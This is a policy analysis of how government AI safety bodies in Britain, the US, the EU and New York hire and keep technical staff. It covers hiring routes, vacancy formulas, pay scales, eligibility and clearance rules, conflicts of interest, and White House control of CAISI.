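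A reserve list can save time if it contains suitable people, because the unit can go straight to interviews. It helps little if the unit needs a specialist in attacking AI models and the last competition was for general administrators. Politis reported that the Commission has advertised contract posts for the AI Office's safety and compliance units.

Flexible hiring routes often lead to temporary jobs. CAISI's notice allowed the center to extend an appointment for up to four years without another competition. That suits an engineer who wants a few years in government, but the center would have to replace that engineer sooner than it would replace a permanent employee.

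Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AISI, told Transformer that the government had deliberately set up the institute outside much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up. That freedom may be one reason AISI has grown faster than the AI Office.

### What direct-hire authority skips

Direct-hire authority lets a US federal agency skip parts of competitive hiring when candidates are scarce or the need is critical. NIST used it for the Frontier Assessment job because of a "severe shortage of candidates", according to CAISI's notice. For such hires, NIST does not rate or rank applicants, and veterans get no preference. Human resources staff forward everyone who meets the minimum qualifications to the selecting official, who can choose any of them.

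This leaves the manager with more to read. If 500 people met the minimum and each two-page résumé took ten minutes, the first reading would take 83 hours, about two working weeks. The notice also included four optional questions and required applicants to certify that no AI had written their answers. These answers were not scored either, so they would give the manager more to read but no ranking.

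Much of the ordinary process stays in place:

- Human resources staff still check every applicant's eligibility and minimum qualifications.
- Federal employees who have lost their posts, or whose posts are surplus, still get priority if they score 85 or higher. NIST therefore has to score these people, even though it scores nobody else.
- Recruits still have to pass a drug test and file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting.
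- They may have to serve a one-year trial period. Their employment then ends unless they receive written certification that keeping them is in the public interest.

The notice also included a way to save time that doesn't depend on the authority. NIST could make more selections from the same pool of applicants and share their applications with other NIST managers who had similar openings. The second and third recruits from one advertisement need no new job description or advertising period, and the manager has already read their applications. For a center that wants several engineers, this could easily save more time than skipping the ranking.

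Direct-hire authority does not create or fund a post. On 30 September 2026, CAISSI's careers page listed all six teams as not hiring. If the center had no funded posts or was under a hiring freeze, the authority would have made no difference. The remaining option for applicants was a research associateship with the Applied Systems team. Applications go through the National Academies, and NIST lists rounds in February and August.

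### When the clock starts and stops

The US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, has long set agencies a target of 80 days to fill a post, counted from when the manager confirms that the post is needed to the new employee's first day. Advertising a post for 25 days, as CAISI did, would leave 55 days for everything else.

Other employers count from the advertisement, or stop at the accepted offer, which can make a large difference to the reported hiring time. This example of a single hire uses CAISI's advertising period, and all the other durations are assumptions.

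| Stage | Days | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 45 | 45 |
| Job description | 15 | 60 |
| Advertisement | 25 | 85 |
| Assessment | 40 | 125 |
| Offer and acceptance | 10 | 135 |
| Vetting | 60 | 195 |
| Notice period and start | 30 | 225 |

This hire takes 225 days from the manager's request to the first day of work, 165 days from the opening of the advertisement to the first day, and 75 days from the opening to the accepted offer. An official document could report any of these figures as the "time to hire".

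If direct-hire authority halved the assessment stage, the manager's wait would fall from 225 days to 205, or by 9%. Hiring time measured only to the accepted offer would fall from 75 days to 55, or by 27%. The reform would look three times as effective on the second measure, although it would save the same 20 days.

A government-wide average also combines hiring times for AI engineers with those for clerks, nurses and park rangers. A unit that needs rare skills and security checks will probably take longer than average to fill a post, unless it has special hiring powers or a list of people who are ready to start.

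### How many posts will be empty

Even a unit with a full budget has some empty posts, because people leave and their replacements take time to arrive. The vacancy rate depends on how many people leave and how long each post stays empty.

Let S be the number of people in post, a the share of them who leave in a year, and T the years needed to fill a post. The unit loses aS people a year. Each departure leaves a post empty for T years, so on an average day aS × T posts are empty. The authorised posts are the filled and the empty ones together, S + aST. Dividing the empty posts by this total gives:

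**vacancy rate = aT ÷ (1 + aT)**

With 20% turnover and six months to fill a post, aT is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the vacancy rate is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9.1%. If the unit filled posts in three months, the rate would be 4.8%.

| Yearly turnover | 3 months to fill a post | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 23.1% |

Halving turnover has the same effect as halving hiring time, since the formula contains only their product. A manager who can't change the government's vetting rules may still be able to persuade staff to stay longer.

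The Department of Financial Services, the DIGIT Office's parent department, expected to lose 194 people in a year from a workforce of about 1,400, according to figures in PEF's summary, which is a turnover of about 14%. If each post took six months to fill, 6.5% of the department's posts would be empty at any time, or about 94 of the 1,441 that the governor recommended. A department of that size can usually cover a gap by moving somebody from another post.

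A small testing team is less able to do this. If it has two posts for biologists and each is empty 9.1% of the time, at least one of them is empty 17% of the time, or about nine weeks a year. The team has no biologist at all for about three days a year. These figures assume that the two biologists leave independently. If one resigns because the other has gone, or a company hires both, the team will be without a biologist for much longer.

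T must cover the whole time from the day one employee leaves to the day the next one starts, which official figures rarely measure. In the example hire, if the manager can't start recruiting until the post is empty, T is 225 days, and 20% turnover produces a vacancy rate of 11.0%. Using the 75-day figure instead would give 3.9%. An employee who gives three months' notice shortens the gap by letting the manager start early.

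The result also counts new recruits as fully productive from their first day. An engineer who needs three months to learn the test software fills the post during that time but cannot yet do the whole job.

### Growing from nothing

The vacancy formula applies to a unit that has reached its intended size. A new body starts with few or no staff. If it hires the same number of people each year, it grows by less each year, because more people leave as the staff gets larger.

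If the body hires H people a year and loses a share a of its staff, it grows by H − aS a year. Growth stops when the losses equal the hires, which happens at H ÷ a people. For a body that starts with nobody, the staff after t years is:

**staff = (H ÷ a) × (1 − e^(−at))**

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With 20 hires a year and 25% turnover, staff numbers approach a limit of 20 ÷ 0.25, or 80 people. The body has about 18 staff after one year and 31 after two.

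| Hires per year | Turnover | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 18 | 31 | 57 | 80 |
| 20 | 15% | 19 | 35 | 70 | 133 |
| 30 | 25% | 27 | 47 | 86 | 120 |

In the first two years, the number of hires matters much more than turnover. Cutting turnover from 25% to 15% adds one person by the end of the first year, while ten more hires a year add nine. Turnover has a large effect later. After five years, the lower rate has added 13 people, and it raises the headcount at which the body eventually levels off by 53.

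Year one in the table starts when the first recruits arrive. If the body gets its money on 1 January and its first hires take six months, they start arriving in July, and the body has about nine people at the end of the calendar year instead of 18. A legislature that funds an office and starts enforcement twelve months later has to plan for the smaller number or have the parent department lend staff.

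### New York's nine months to a first hire

Hochul proposed the DIGIT Office on 13 January 2026, according to National Law Review, a few weeks after she signed the RAISE Act. Her budget followed on 20 January. The New York State Senate's *Staff Analysis of the 2026-27 Executive Budget* (2026) describes a request of $21.2 million for the new office and $7 million to support its full-time equivalents, but doesn't make clear whether the $21.2 million includes the $7 million. The whole Department of Financial Services would get 52 more full-time equivalents. Some of these may be for its work on insurance reform, so the DIGIT Office would get at most 52.

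The legislature cut Hochul's proposed funding for the office by about half. The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026), dated 27 May, lists $10.4 million for the office, $10.8 million less than she had requested. The legislature also dropped her plan to regulate data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The staff analysis had named data brokers alongside AI developers as businesses the new office would oversee, so part of the cut may reflect that it would have fewer businesses to oversee.

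Finance.ua reported in September that the $10.4 million has to pay for IT systems as well as a team, and that the state had not yet said how large the office would be. The department's payroll in the previous year's proposal was $227 million for 1,441 people, or about $158,000 each. At that rate, the $7 million Hochul wanted for the office's staff would have paid for roughly 44 people. If the legislature cut the staff money in the same proportion as the total, about $3.4 million remains, enough for about 22. The number could well be lower, because AI specialists may be paid more than the department's average employee and the payroll figure may not include benefits.

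On 21 September Hochul announced the appointment of Marc Gilman as deputy director, 251 days after she proposed the office and 117 days after the date of the budget report. New York filled the post in about half the time of the 225-day example if the count starts from the budget report, though the department may have started looking for candidates before the budget passed. The money was late, since the report is dated eight weeks after New York's fiscal year began on 1 April.

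Gilman was appointed 102 days before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the office had requested another post on the day of the announcement and taken six months to fill it, the new employee would start in late March, nearly three months into enforcement. Anyone starting by January would have to be hired through a faster route or from a search already under way in September.

The office nevertheless met its first deadline. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that it had opened registration for developers by mid-November. WRFA reports that Hochul had brought in the Department of Financial Services, the state's Office of Information Technology Services and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services to carry out the law. Such agencies know well how to set up a registration system, but they will have less experience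 of handling the first incident reports.

The parent department has expanded units quickly before. Its acting superintendent told the legislature that headcount at the bureau for insurance fraud had grown by 28% in six months, and that the team regulating virtual currency had tripled under her leadership (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). She ran that division for four years, so the team grew by roughly a third a year on average. Both units already had managers to do the interviewing, and fraud investigators are probably easier to find than people who can judge a frontier developer's risk assessment. These figures suggest that the department's procedures need not hold the DIGIT Office back, but they don't show that the office will find the specialists it needs.

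### The AI Office's two years to 140 staff

On 29 May 2024 the European Commission set out the structure of its AI Office. The office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). It reached that number about two years later.

| Date | Staff of the whole office | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140, announced for June | Law Society Gazette |
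| December 2024 | About 85 | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | Pisonero Hernández |

Both figures of 140 are totals for the whole office, but they may not cover the same units. The 2024 announcement named divisions for compliance, safety, research, international engagement and AI strategy. The office now has six units, one of which deals with health and life sciences. Neither total is fully broken down by unit, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the increase came from recruitment and how much, if any, from moving existing teams into the office. It's safer to say that the office took two years to reach its announced total than that it filled the 140 posts it had planned.

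The office's growth also slowed. It added about 40 people between December 2024 and autumn 2025, or roughly four a month, but only about 15 over the following nine months or so, fewer than two a month. The planned 35 recruits would have taken it to 160 by the end of 2025. Either the Commission hired fewer people than it intended, or some new arrivals replaced people who had left.

The Commission's senior post of lead scientific adviser took especially long to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025, as Transformer reported. By about the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, according to Politis. If this is the same post under a slightly different title, it took between nine and twenty months after the closing date to fill. The adviser helps evaluate general-purpose models,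 and the rules for those models began to apply in August 2025, while the post was empty.

MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the office plans to hire 53 more people, but only 38 of them would be new staff under the Commission's proposal.

The office will still have to hire more people than it adds, to replace those who leave. Suppose the safety and compliance units start 2027 with the 71 people they had in mid-2026, fill their 40 or so new posts and lose 15% of their staff during the year, a rate close to the New York department's turnover. They would lose about 14 people, so they would need 54 hires to finish the year with 111. That is about one hire a week for two units that also have to train the new staff, and twice the 27 technology specialists the Commission recruited for the office in two hiring rounds in 2024.

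### How fast AISI grew

Britain's AISI started as a government taskforce in 2023 and reported around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. To reach 250 in roughly two years, it needed about 125 hires a year if nobody left, or about 160 with 25% turnover. That is a new employee every two or three days, though transfers from elsewhere in government would reduce the number of outside hires.

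The AI Office grew more slowly than AISI over the same period, adding four people a month. AISI had more than 150 staff in December 2024, according to Voss, so it added up to 100 people in eight months, or about 12 a month.

AISI's freedom from ordinary procedure probably explains some of the difference, but it had other advantages. It began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to Centre for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. It could also pay above usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. A government that copied AISI's hiring procedure without its budget, pay or wider pool of candidates should expect slower growth.

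Technical recruitment was also slower than the total suggests. At 25% turnover, AISI needed about 57 technical hires a year, or a little over one a week, to reach 90 technical staff by August 2025. An undated AISI web page now gives the number as "over 100". If that figure is from 2026, AISI may have added as few as a dozen technical people since August 2025.

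## Pay, eligibility rules and turnover

AISI and CAISI advertise almost the same top salary for technical staff, £145,000 (about $195,000) in London and $197,200 in Washington. But AISI has more than three times as many people, so most of the difference in size must have other causes, such as their budgets and the rules on who may apply. Pay is a bigger problem for the EU AI Office, where even the most experienced technical recruits start at less than half of those top salaries.

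### Advertised salaries

The jobs compared here all involve testing what AI models can do. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* notice, which closed on 30 September 2026, is for researchers and engineers who attack models' safeguards. The CAISI pay figure comes from the notice that NIST published in February 2026 for the Frontier Assessment team. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises jobs in 2027 for technology specialists, who are paid on the EU's common scale for contract staff. The company pay figure comes from Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, a notice for people who study AI models' hacking abilities and build defences against them.

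| Employer | Job | Annual salary | In US dollars | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Red-team researcher or engineer | £65,000–£145,000 | about $87,000–$195,000 | September 2026 |
| CAISSI | Member of technical staff | $121,785–$197,200 | $121,785–$197,200 | February 2026 |
| AI Office | Technology specialist, starting pay | €53,392–€77,335 | about $63,000–$91,000 | Call of July 2026, pay scale of July 2025 |
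| Anthropic | Red-team researcher or engineer, cyber | $320,000–$850,000 | $320,000–$850,000 | 2026 |

The conversions use the rates in The New York Times in May 2026 for sterling and in Transformer in autumn 2025 for the euro.

Anthropic's lowest and highest salaries are 1.6 and 4.3 times CAISSI's highest salary. These figures exclude company shares. Transformer reported that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure pay packages.

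Governments are unlikely to close this pay gap. CAISI's whole appropriation of $10 million would pay 31 people at the bottom of Anthropic's salary range, with nothing left for benefits or computing.

### How each government sets pay

AISI pays a base salary similar to ordinary civil service pay, plus a technical allowance. At the lowest of the five advertised levels, the base is £39,850 and the allowance is between £25,150 and £35,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half of the total. These jobs are outside the Digital, Data and Technology framework, the civil service's usual scheme for paying technical specialists extra. Senior leaders can earn more than £145,000, according to The Star.

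The allowance costs the government less than the same amount of base pay because the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to base pay. At the top level, the government saves about £20,400 a year per person, and the employee receives that much less in pension contributions.

NIST combines several federal grades into wide pay bands and ties pay to performance. CAISI's technical jobs are in bands IV and V. In Washington, non-supervisors earn $121,785 to $187,093 in band IV and $169,279 to $197,200 in band V (NIST, 2026). Managers can therefore offer somewhat more to a strong candidate, up to a fixed ceiling.

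The pay ceiling has the most effect in San Francisco, where CAISSI has its second office and Anthropic's red-team job is based. NIST (2026) starts band V there at $184,950 but keeps the $197,200 maximum, so a senior engineer can gain at most $12,250 in pay rises.

The Commission has the least flexibility because years of experience determine the starting grade. For contract agents in Function Group IV, the group for the AI Office's technology specialists, the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) lists a starting grade of 13 for recruits with less than five years' experience, 14 for those with five to 17 years, and 16 for those with 17 or more. Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025) gives the basic monthly salaries for these grades as €4,449, €5,034 and €6,445. An exceptional engineer with six years' experience therefore starts on the same pay as an average engineer with the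 same experience.

EU staff pay income tax to the EU instead of to a member state, at rates rising from 8% to 45% of taxable salary. They also pay pension and insurance contributions and a solidarity levy. People who move from another country may get an expatriation allowance of 16% of basic salary. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, calculates that a grade 14 employee takes home €4,051 a month without allowances and €4,878 with the expatriation allowance. EU salaries are 2.7% higher in Frankfurt than in Brussels to reflect living costs, so the AI Office's equivalents are about €3,940 and €4,750. With the allowance, a recruit who moves to Brussels for the job would take home about 94% of basic salary, so the table's pre-tax comparison understates the AI Office's offer.

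Family circumstances can affect take-home pay at the AI Office more than experience does. In 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* estimated that a technology specialist with more than five years' experience would take home about €490 a month more than one with two years, and that having two children under six would add €1,500 a month.

### Who may apply

CAISSI employs only US citizens, and NIST expects them to work in person. The AI Office requires EU citizenship, satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language and a pass in a multiple-choice test for contract staff. Applicants can apply once they have registered for the test.

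AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Xander Davies, one of the two leaders of its misuse red team, is an American who came to London after studying at Harvard.

These rules give AISI a much larger pool of candidates than CAISI or the AI Office. Leaving aside dual nationals, an American engineer could apply to AISI or CAISI, and a French engineer to AISI or the AI Office, while a Briton, a Canadian or an Indian could apply only to AISI. AI companies recruit from a similarly wide pool, and Anthropic sponsors visas for many of its recruits.

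The AI Office also faces pressure to balance its staff among the EU's 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he did not think there was a fixed requirement and that an implicit political wish for diverse perspectives was more likely. Transformer reported that the pressure had slowed hiring and further reduced an already small pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that European AI experts often moved to the United States for higher pay or chose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels.

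### What a recruit may see

Even if AISI can hire a foreign researcher, that person may not be allowed to see classified material. Recruits to the misuse red team need a criminal record check and the government's baseline security check before they start, and AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for a further counter-terrorist check.

The requirements are stricter for the AI Security Institute (AISI) role of *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. It requires Security Check (SC) clearance, for which candidates should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. AISI sponsors the application, but an engineer who moved to the UK in 2026 might have to wait until 2031 to meet the residence condition.

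Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that security clearance is slow and restrictive, and that specialists who have not lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified discussions. Such a specialist could find a dangerous flaw in a model but have to rely on a colleague to explain it at a classified briefing. If only one of a team's two biologists has clearance, the other cannot check classified work.

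For a post on its cyber team, CAISI instead accepted only applicants who already held a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence (TS/SCI), because the job required immediate access to classified material. This avoids a long wait after the offer, but it excludes most engineers at AI companies and universities, since people usually get such a clearance through work for the military, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors.

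### Who leaves

AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office have no published turnover rates. The available evidence consists of individual moves, contract rules and comments from former staff.

At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, according to LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. They made up under 2% of the office's roughly 125 staff at the time, or 7% of the 27 technology specialists recruited in 2024 if both were in that group. Other leavers may not have posted about their moves. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved in the other direction, from AISI to the AI Office's safety unit.

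The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had "experienced departures" but gave no number. In a center of about 40 people, four departures in a year would be 10% turnover and eight would be 20%. The best-documented departure is that of the director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Fixed-term contracts will cause some turnover even among staff who like the job. The AI Office's technology specialists start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. According to the European Commission's *Administrative Assistant* (2026), time worked in any EU institution generally counts toward the six-year maximum. A specialist who has already spent four years on such contracts elsewhere in the Commission could therefore stay only two more.

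If all staff were on six-year contracts and served them in full, about 17% would leave each year. With a four-year limit, like the one in CAISI's Frontier Assessment notice, 25% would leave each year. If each post took six months to fill, about 8% of posts would be empty with six-year contracts and about 11% with the four-year limit. These rates would be higher if people left early and lower if some got permanent posts.

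The departures may also come all at once. The AI Office expects to fill about 40 contract posts in 2027. If those recruits all stayed for six years, they would leave in 2033, and the safety and compliance units would lose more than a third of their expected staff of 111. The Commission could avoid this by holding a competition for permanent specialist posts a few years earlier.

Staff may also leave because they can't advance. Wallich said rigid promotion structures in the UK government can frustrate staff. In the EU institutions, employees move up one pay step automatically after two years. According to AMLA, the first step raises the basic salary of a temporary employee at grade AD 5 by 4.2%. A specialist whose market value has doubled in that time would have to leave to earn what they are now worth.

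### Whether pay is the main obstacle

Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete for AI expertise. Baneth said the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from companies.

AISI's hiring record is the main evidence against this view. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI, but they are weak evidence about the advertised salaries because both are senior and the £145,000 limit does not apply to senior leaders. The Star reported that many AISI workers gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". This is better evidence, but it covers only people who accepted AISI's offers. To show how many candidates it loses over pay, AISI would have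 to publish how many declined and why.

The comparison with CAISSI is more useful. The two bodies have similar top salaries, and CAISSI pays considerably more at the junior end. The American center may still find it harder to recruit, since it often competes with employers in San Francisco, where companies probably pay more than in London. But the center wasn't hiring at the end of September 2026, so higher salaries would not have brought in more staff at that point.

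Governments can offer recruits other benefits. AISI advertises early access to several companies' unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product deadlines and opportunities to publish. A company researcher may have more computing power but will mostly work on that company's own models, whereas a researcher at AISI can compare Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. In spring 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public.

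CAISSI also tests unreleased models, so access can't explain its difficulties either. Some of them might arise because the center has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported, which makes it less attractive to scientists who need papers for their next job. The AI Office only gained the legal power to demand access to models in August 2026, so earlier recruits could not be sure how much testing they would do.

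A sense of mission matters to people who take a large pay cut to work in government, but Anthropic's job notice also offers work that will make the world safer, at several times the salary. The more distinctive appeal of a government post is independence from the company whose model is being tested.

Offer speed is probably the cheapest of these factors to improve. The AI Office has lost candidates during its months-long selection. AISI's process can have six stages, including technical and behavioural interviews. Wallich said that AISI had tried "Class Approvals", which allow faster hiring under the usual interview and oversight standards. He also warned that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make it harder to recognise people with rare technical skills.

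Pay is probably the main obstacle for the AI Office when it competes for staff with AISI, which can offer an experienced engineer about twice as much before tax. Pay explains less of why CAISSI is smaller than AISI. All three bodies pay far less than AI companies, so they have to rely on people who want the work enough to accept lower pay.

### Staff who come from the companies, or go back

AISI's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, whose models the institute tests. These people know how the companies work and where to look for weaknesses. They may also own shares in a former employer, have friends there or hope to return.

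Shares are the easiest of these conflicts to remove, but selling them can be expensive. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company's valuation was about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Star reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. A stake worth $100,000 at the earlier valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the later one, or less if the company has issued new shares since. For an early employee of an AI company, having to sell could be a stronger reason to refuse a government job than the salary.

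CAISSI's technical staff must renew their confidential financial disclosure every year, and the AI Office's new posts are also subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Employers use the disclosures to identify staff with conflicts, who are then usually barred from work involving the company concerned. This quickly causes gaps in a small team. If one of two cybersecurity specialists came from OpenAI and may not work on its models, only the other can test them.

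Excluding former company staff altogether would do even more harm, because few people elsewhere have trained or attacked the most advanced models. The White House had CAISI's director Collin Burns removed in April 2026 after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Other company researchers may now doubt that CAISI would keep them.

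Movement from government to AI companies is harder to control. Willison (2026) noted that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, had been a special adviser on AI, science and technology to Boris Johnson, then prime minister. Graham held that post before AISI existed, so his career doesn't show that testers are lenient with future employers. But a tester who hopes to join a company might avoid criticising it in public. The same hope could also make a tester more critical, since finding a serious flaw is a good way to impress a company's security team.

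A common safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for companies they assessed. This is hard to combine with fixed-term contracts. An AI Office specialist who reaches the six-year limit has to find another job, and the companies the office supervises are among the most likely employers. If the Commission barred its specialists from those companies for a year without paying them, fewer people would apply to the office. Permanent posts or pay during the cooling-off period would reduce the problem. At grade 14, a year's basic salary is about €60,000.

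## What the parent department controls

A parent department can change how much an AI safety unit gets done without hiring or dismissing anyone. CAISSI kept testing models after June 2026, but it stopped publishing its assessments, and from July until at least early November it had no permanent director. The department can also change staff numbers directly, for example by setting the unit's budget or deciding whether it can replace people who leave.

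The parent department rarely makes these decisions alone. Legislatures set budgets, and presidents and prime ministers can overrule the minister in charge. But a small unit depends on its parent to ask for the money, defend its posts and pass on instructions from above.

### Money, posts and hiring freezes

A budget line is money the legislature or parent department sets aside for the unit by name. Without one, the unit's head has to compete with the rest of the department for funding every year. Roll Call reported that Congress gave the center "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, which limits what NIST may spend on it but doesn't guarantee a minimum.

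A flat budget also pays for fewer people each year as costs rise. The center received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If an employee cost $250,000 in 2024 and costs rose by 3% a year, the money would have paid for 40 people in 2024 and fewer than 38 in 2026.

The center's $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund helps now but could tighten its budget later. If the center had to repay the full amount from its appropriation over five years, it would lose $2 million a year, the cost of eight people at the same rate.

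The number of authorised posts is a separate limit, so a unit can have money and still be unable to hire. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the main House bill on the center, proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" it could employ. Roll Call reported that he withdrew the amendment after acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear. If the cap stays, the center may have to spend part of any larger budget on computing, contractors or other kinds of staff.

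A hiring freeze stops recruitment even for posts that are funded and approved. President Trump froze federal civilian hiring on 20 January 2025, with exceptions for areas such as national security and public safety, and extended the freeze until 15 October. A unit of 40 people with 20% annual turnover and no hiring during those nine months would have shrunk to about 35. If the first replacements then took 225 days to arrive, as in the example hire, the unit would have fallen to about 31 before they started. CAISI was advertising jobs by December 2025, so the freeze can't explain why all six teams had closed recruitment in September 2026.

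### Recruitment and pay

Most small units recruit through the parent's personnel office, where their vacancies join the department's queue. If the office can start ten recruitments a week and already has 120 waiting, a new request waits 12 weeks before anyone advertises the job. If the AI unit has five vacancies and the department puts them first, the other requests wait only half a week longer. Giving a small unit priority therefore delays the parent's other hiring very little, and a minister can usually grant it without new money or a new law.

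The parent department's pay system is harder to change. Britain's science department lets AISI pay a technical allowance on top of civil service salaries, while NIST's pay bands stop at $197,200. Departments often resist allowances like AISI's because other specialists on the same grade will ask for them too. A department can afford one only if it can defend limiting it to a single unit. An extra $20,000 a year for 40 AI testers costs $800,000, but the same rise for all 1,400 people in a department the size of New York's financial regulator costs $28 million.

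### Director, reporting line and publication

The director decides which models to test first, approves recruits and negotiates with companies for access. An acting director has the same authority but may have another full-time job, and may leave long-term plans to a successor. Under an acting director, recruits are also less sure what they will be working on in a year.

Reporting to a more senior official can help the unit get quick decisions and settle disputes with other agencies, but it also brings more requests. If two additional superiors each wanted a weekly briefing that took 15 hours to prepare, the unit would spend nearly one employee's working time on these briefings.

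Publishing lets outside researchers find mistakes in the unit's tests and reuse its methods. It takes time, because staff have to write for readers without access to the model and remove details that could help an attacker. A parent department that stops publication therefore frees some hours for testing, but the unit loses the outside checks and the public can no longer tell what the testers found.

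### CAISSI from 2025 to late 2026

Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after the change of president. That month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 people, many of them still in their trial period. The report relied on unnamed sources and described a plan for all of NIST, so we can't tell from it how many people the center lost.

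In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center, dropping the word "safety". Administration officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. At a House hearing in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the center should focus on standards, the work NIST did best.

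The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he became director, Transformer reported. The Associated Press report on ABC News says he was fired, while *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says the White House asked him to resign. The explanation that officials objected to his past work for Anthropic rests on unnamed sources.

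In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Anonymous sources told the Journal that the White House ordered the removal.

The halt to publication followed in June. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop issuing model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) identifies the order as Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, which sets up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The government is to choose the models using classified benchmarks, so agencies would have to keep some of the resulting material secret even without the halt.

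A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work to the Journal, but her published statement neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The evidence for the halt is stronger than the evidence for the reason behind it. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, and the Associated Press reported in November that the center was still not publishing, five months after the apparently temporary measure began.

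Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head, but gave no reason for Fall's departure, according to Financial Express. An unnamed department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, the center had gone without a long-term director since Burns left in April. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but had not named one by 8 November, almost 16 weeks after the announcement.

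The autumn reports concern who directs the center. The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA on 12 October. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department.

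In November two former officials, also speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions. In both accounts the White House was taking more control, but the earlier account describes a planned move and the AP's describes an informal arrangement. The White House's role was probably growing, but its exact form is unknown.

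A third group, the Super Intelligence Force, may also give instructions. In October Trump named four officials to lead it, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, coordinating AI policy across the government. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that the force has no statutory authority. It can therefore coordinate departments, but it has to rely on their legal powers.

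### More influence or more independence

The case for moving the center closer to the president is that its work has had little effect from inside NIST. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, the center seems to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. A White House official told The Information that the center's leaders were being moved because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

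Supporters of the move also expect it to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have some encouragement from Kratsios, who in January wanted the center to focus on standards but in July told Congress that it needed more resources to recruit people for testing and evaluation. A unit whose leaders see him every week is better placed to persuade him to repeat that to the president's budget officials.

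Critics told the Associated Press that political officials could change or suppress findings to suit the AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run institutions like this one. An administration in a dispute with one company could also press the testers to judge that company's models harshly, and the center's staff have already seen their director removed during the government's feud with Anthropic.

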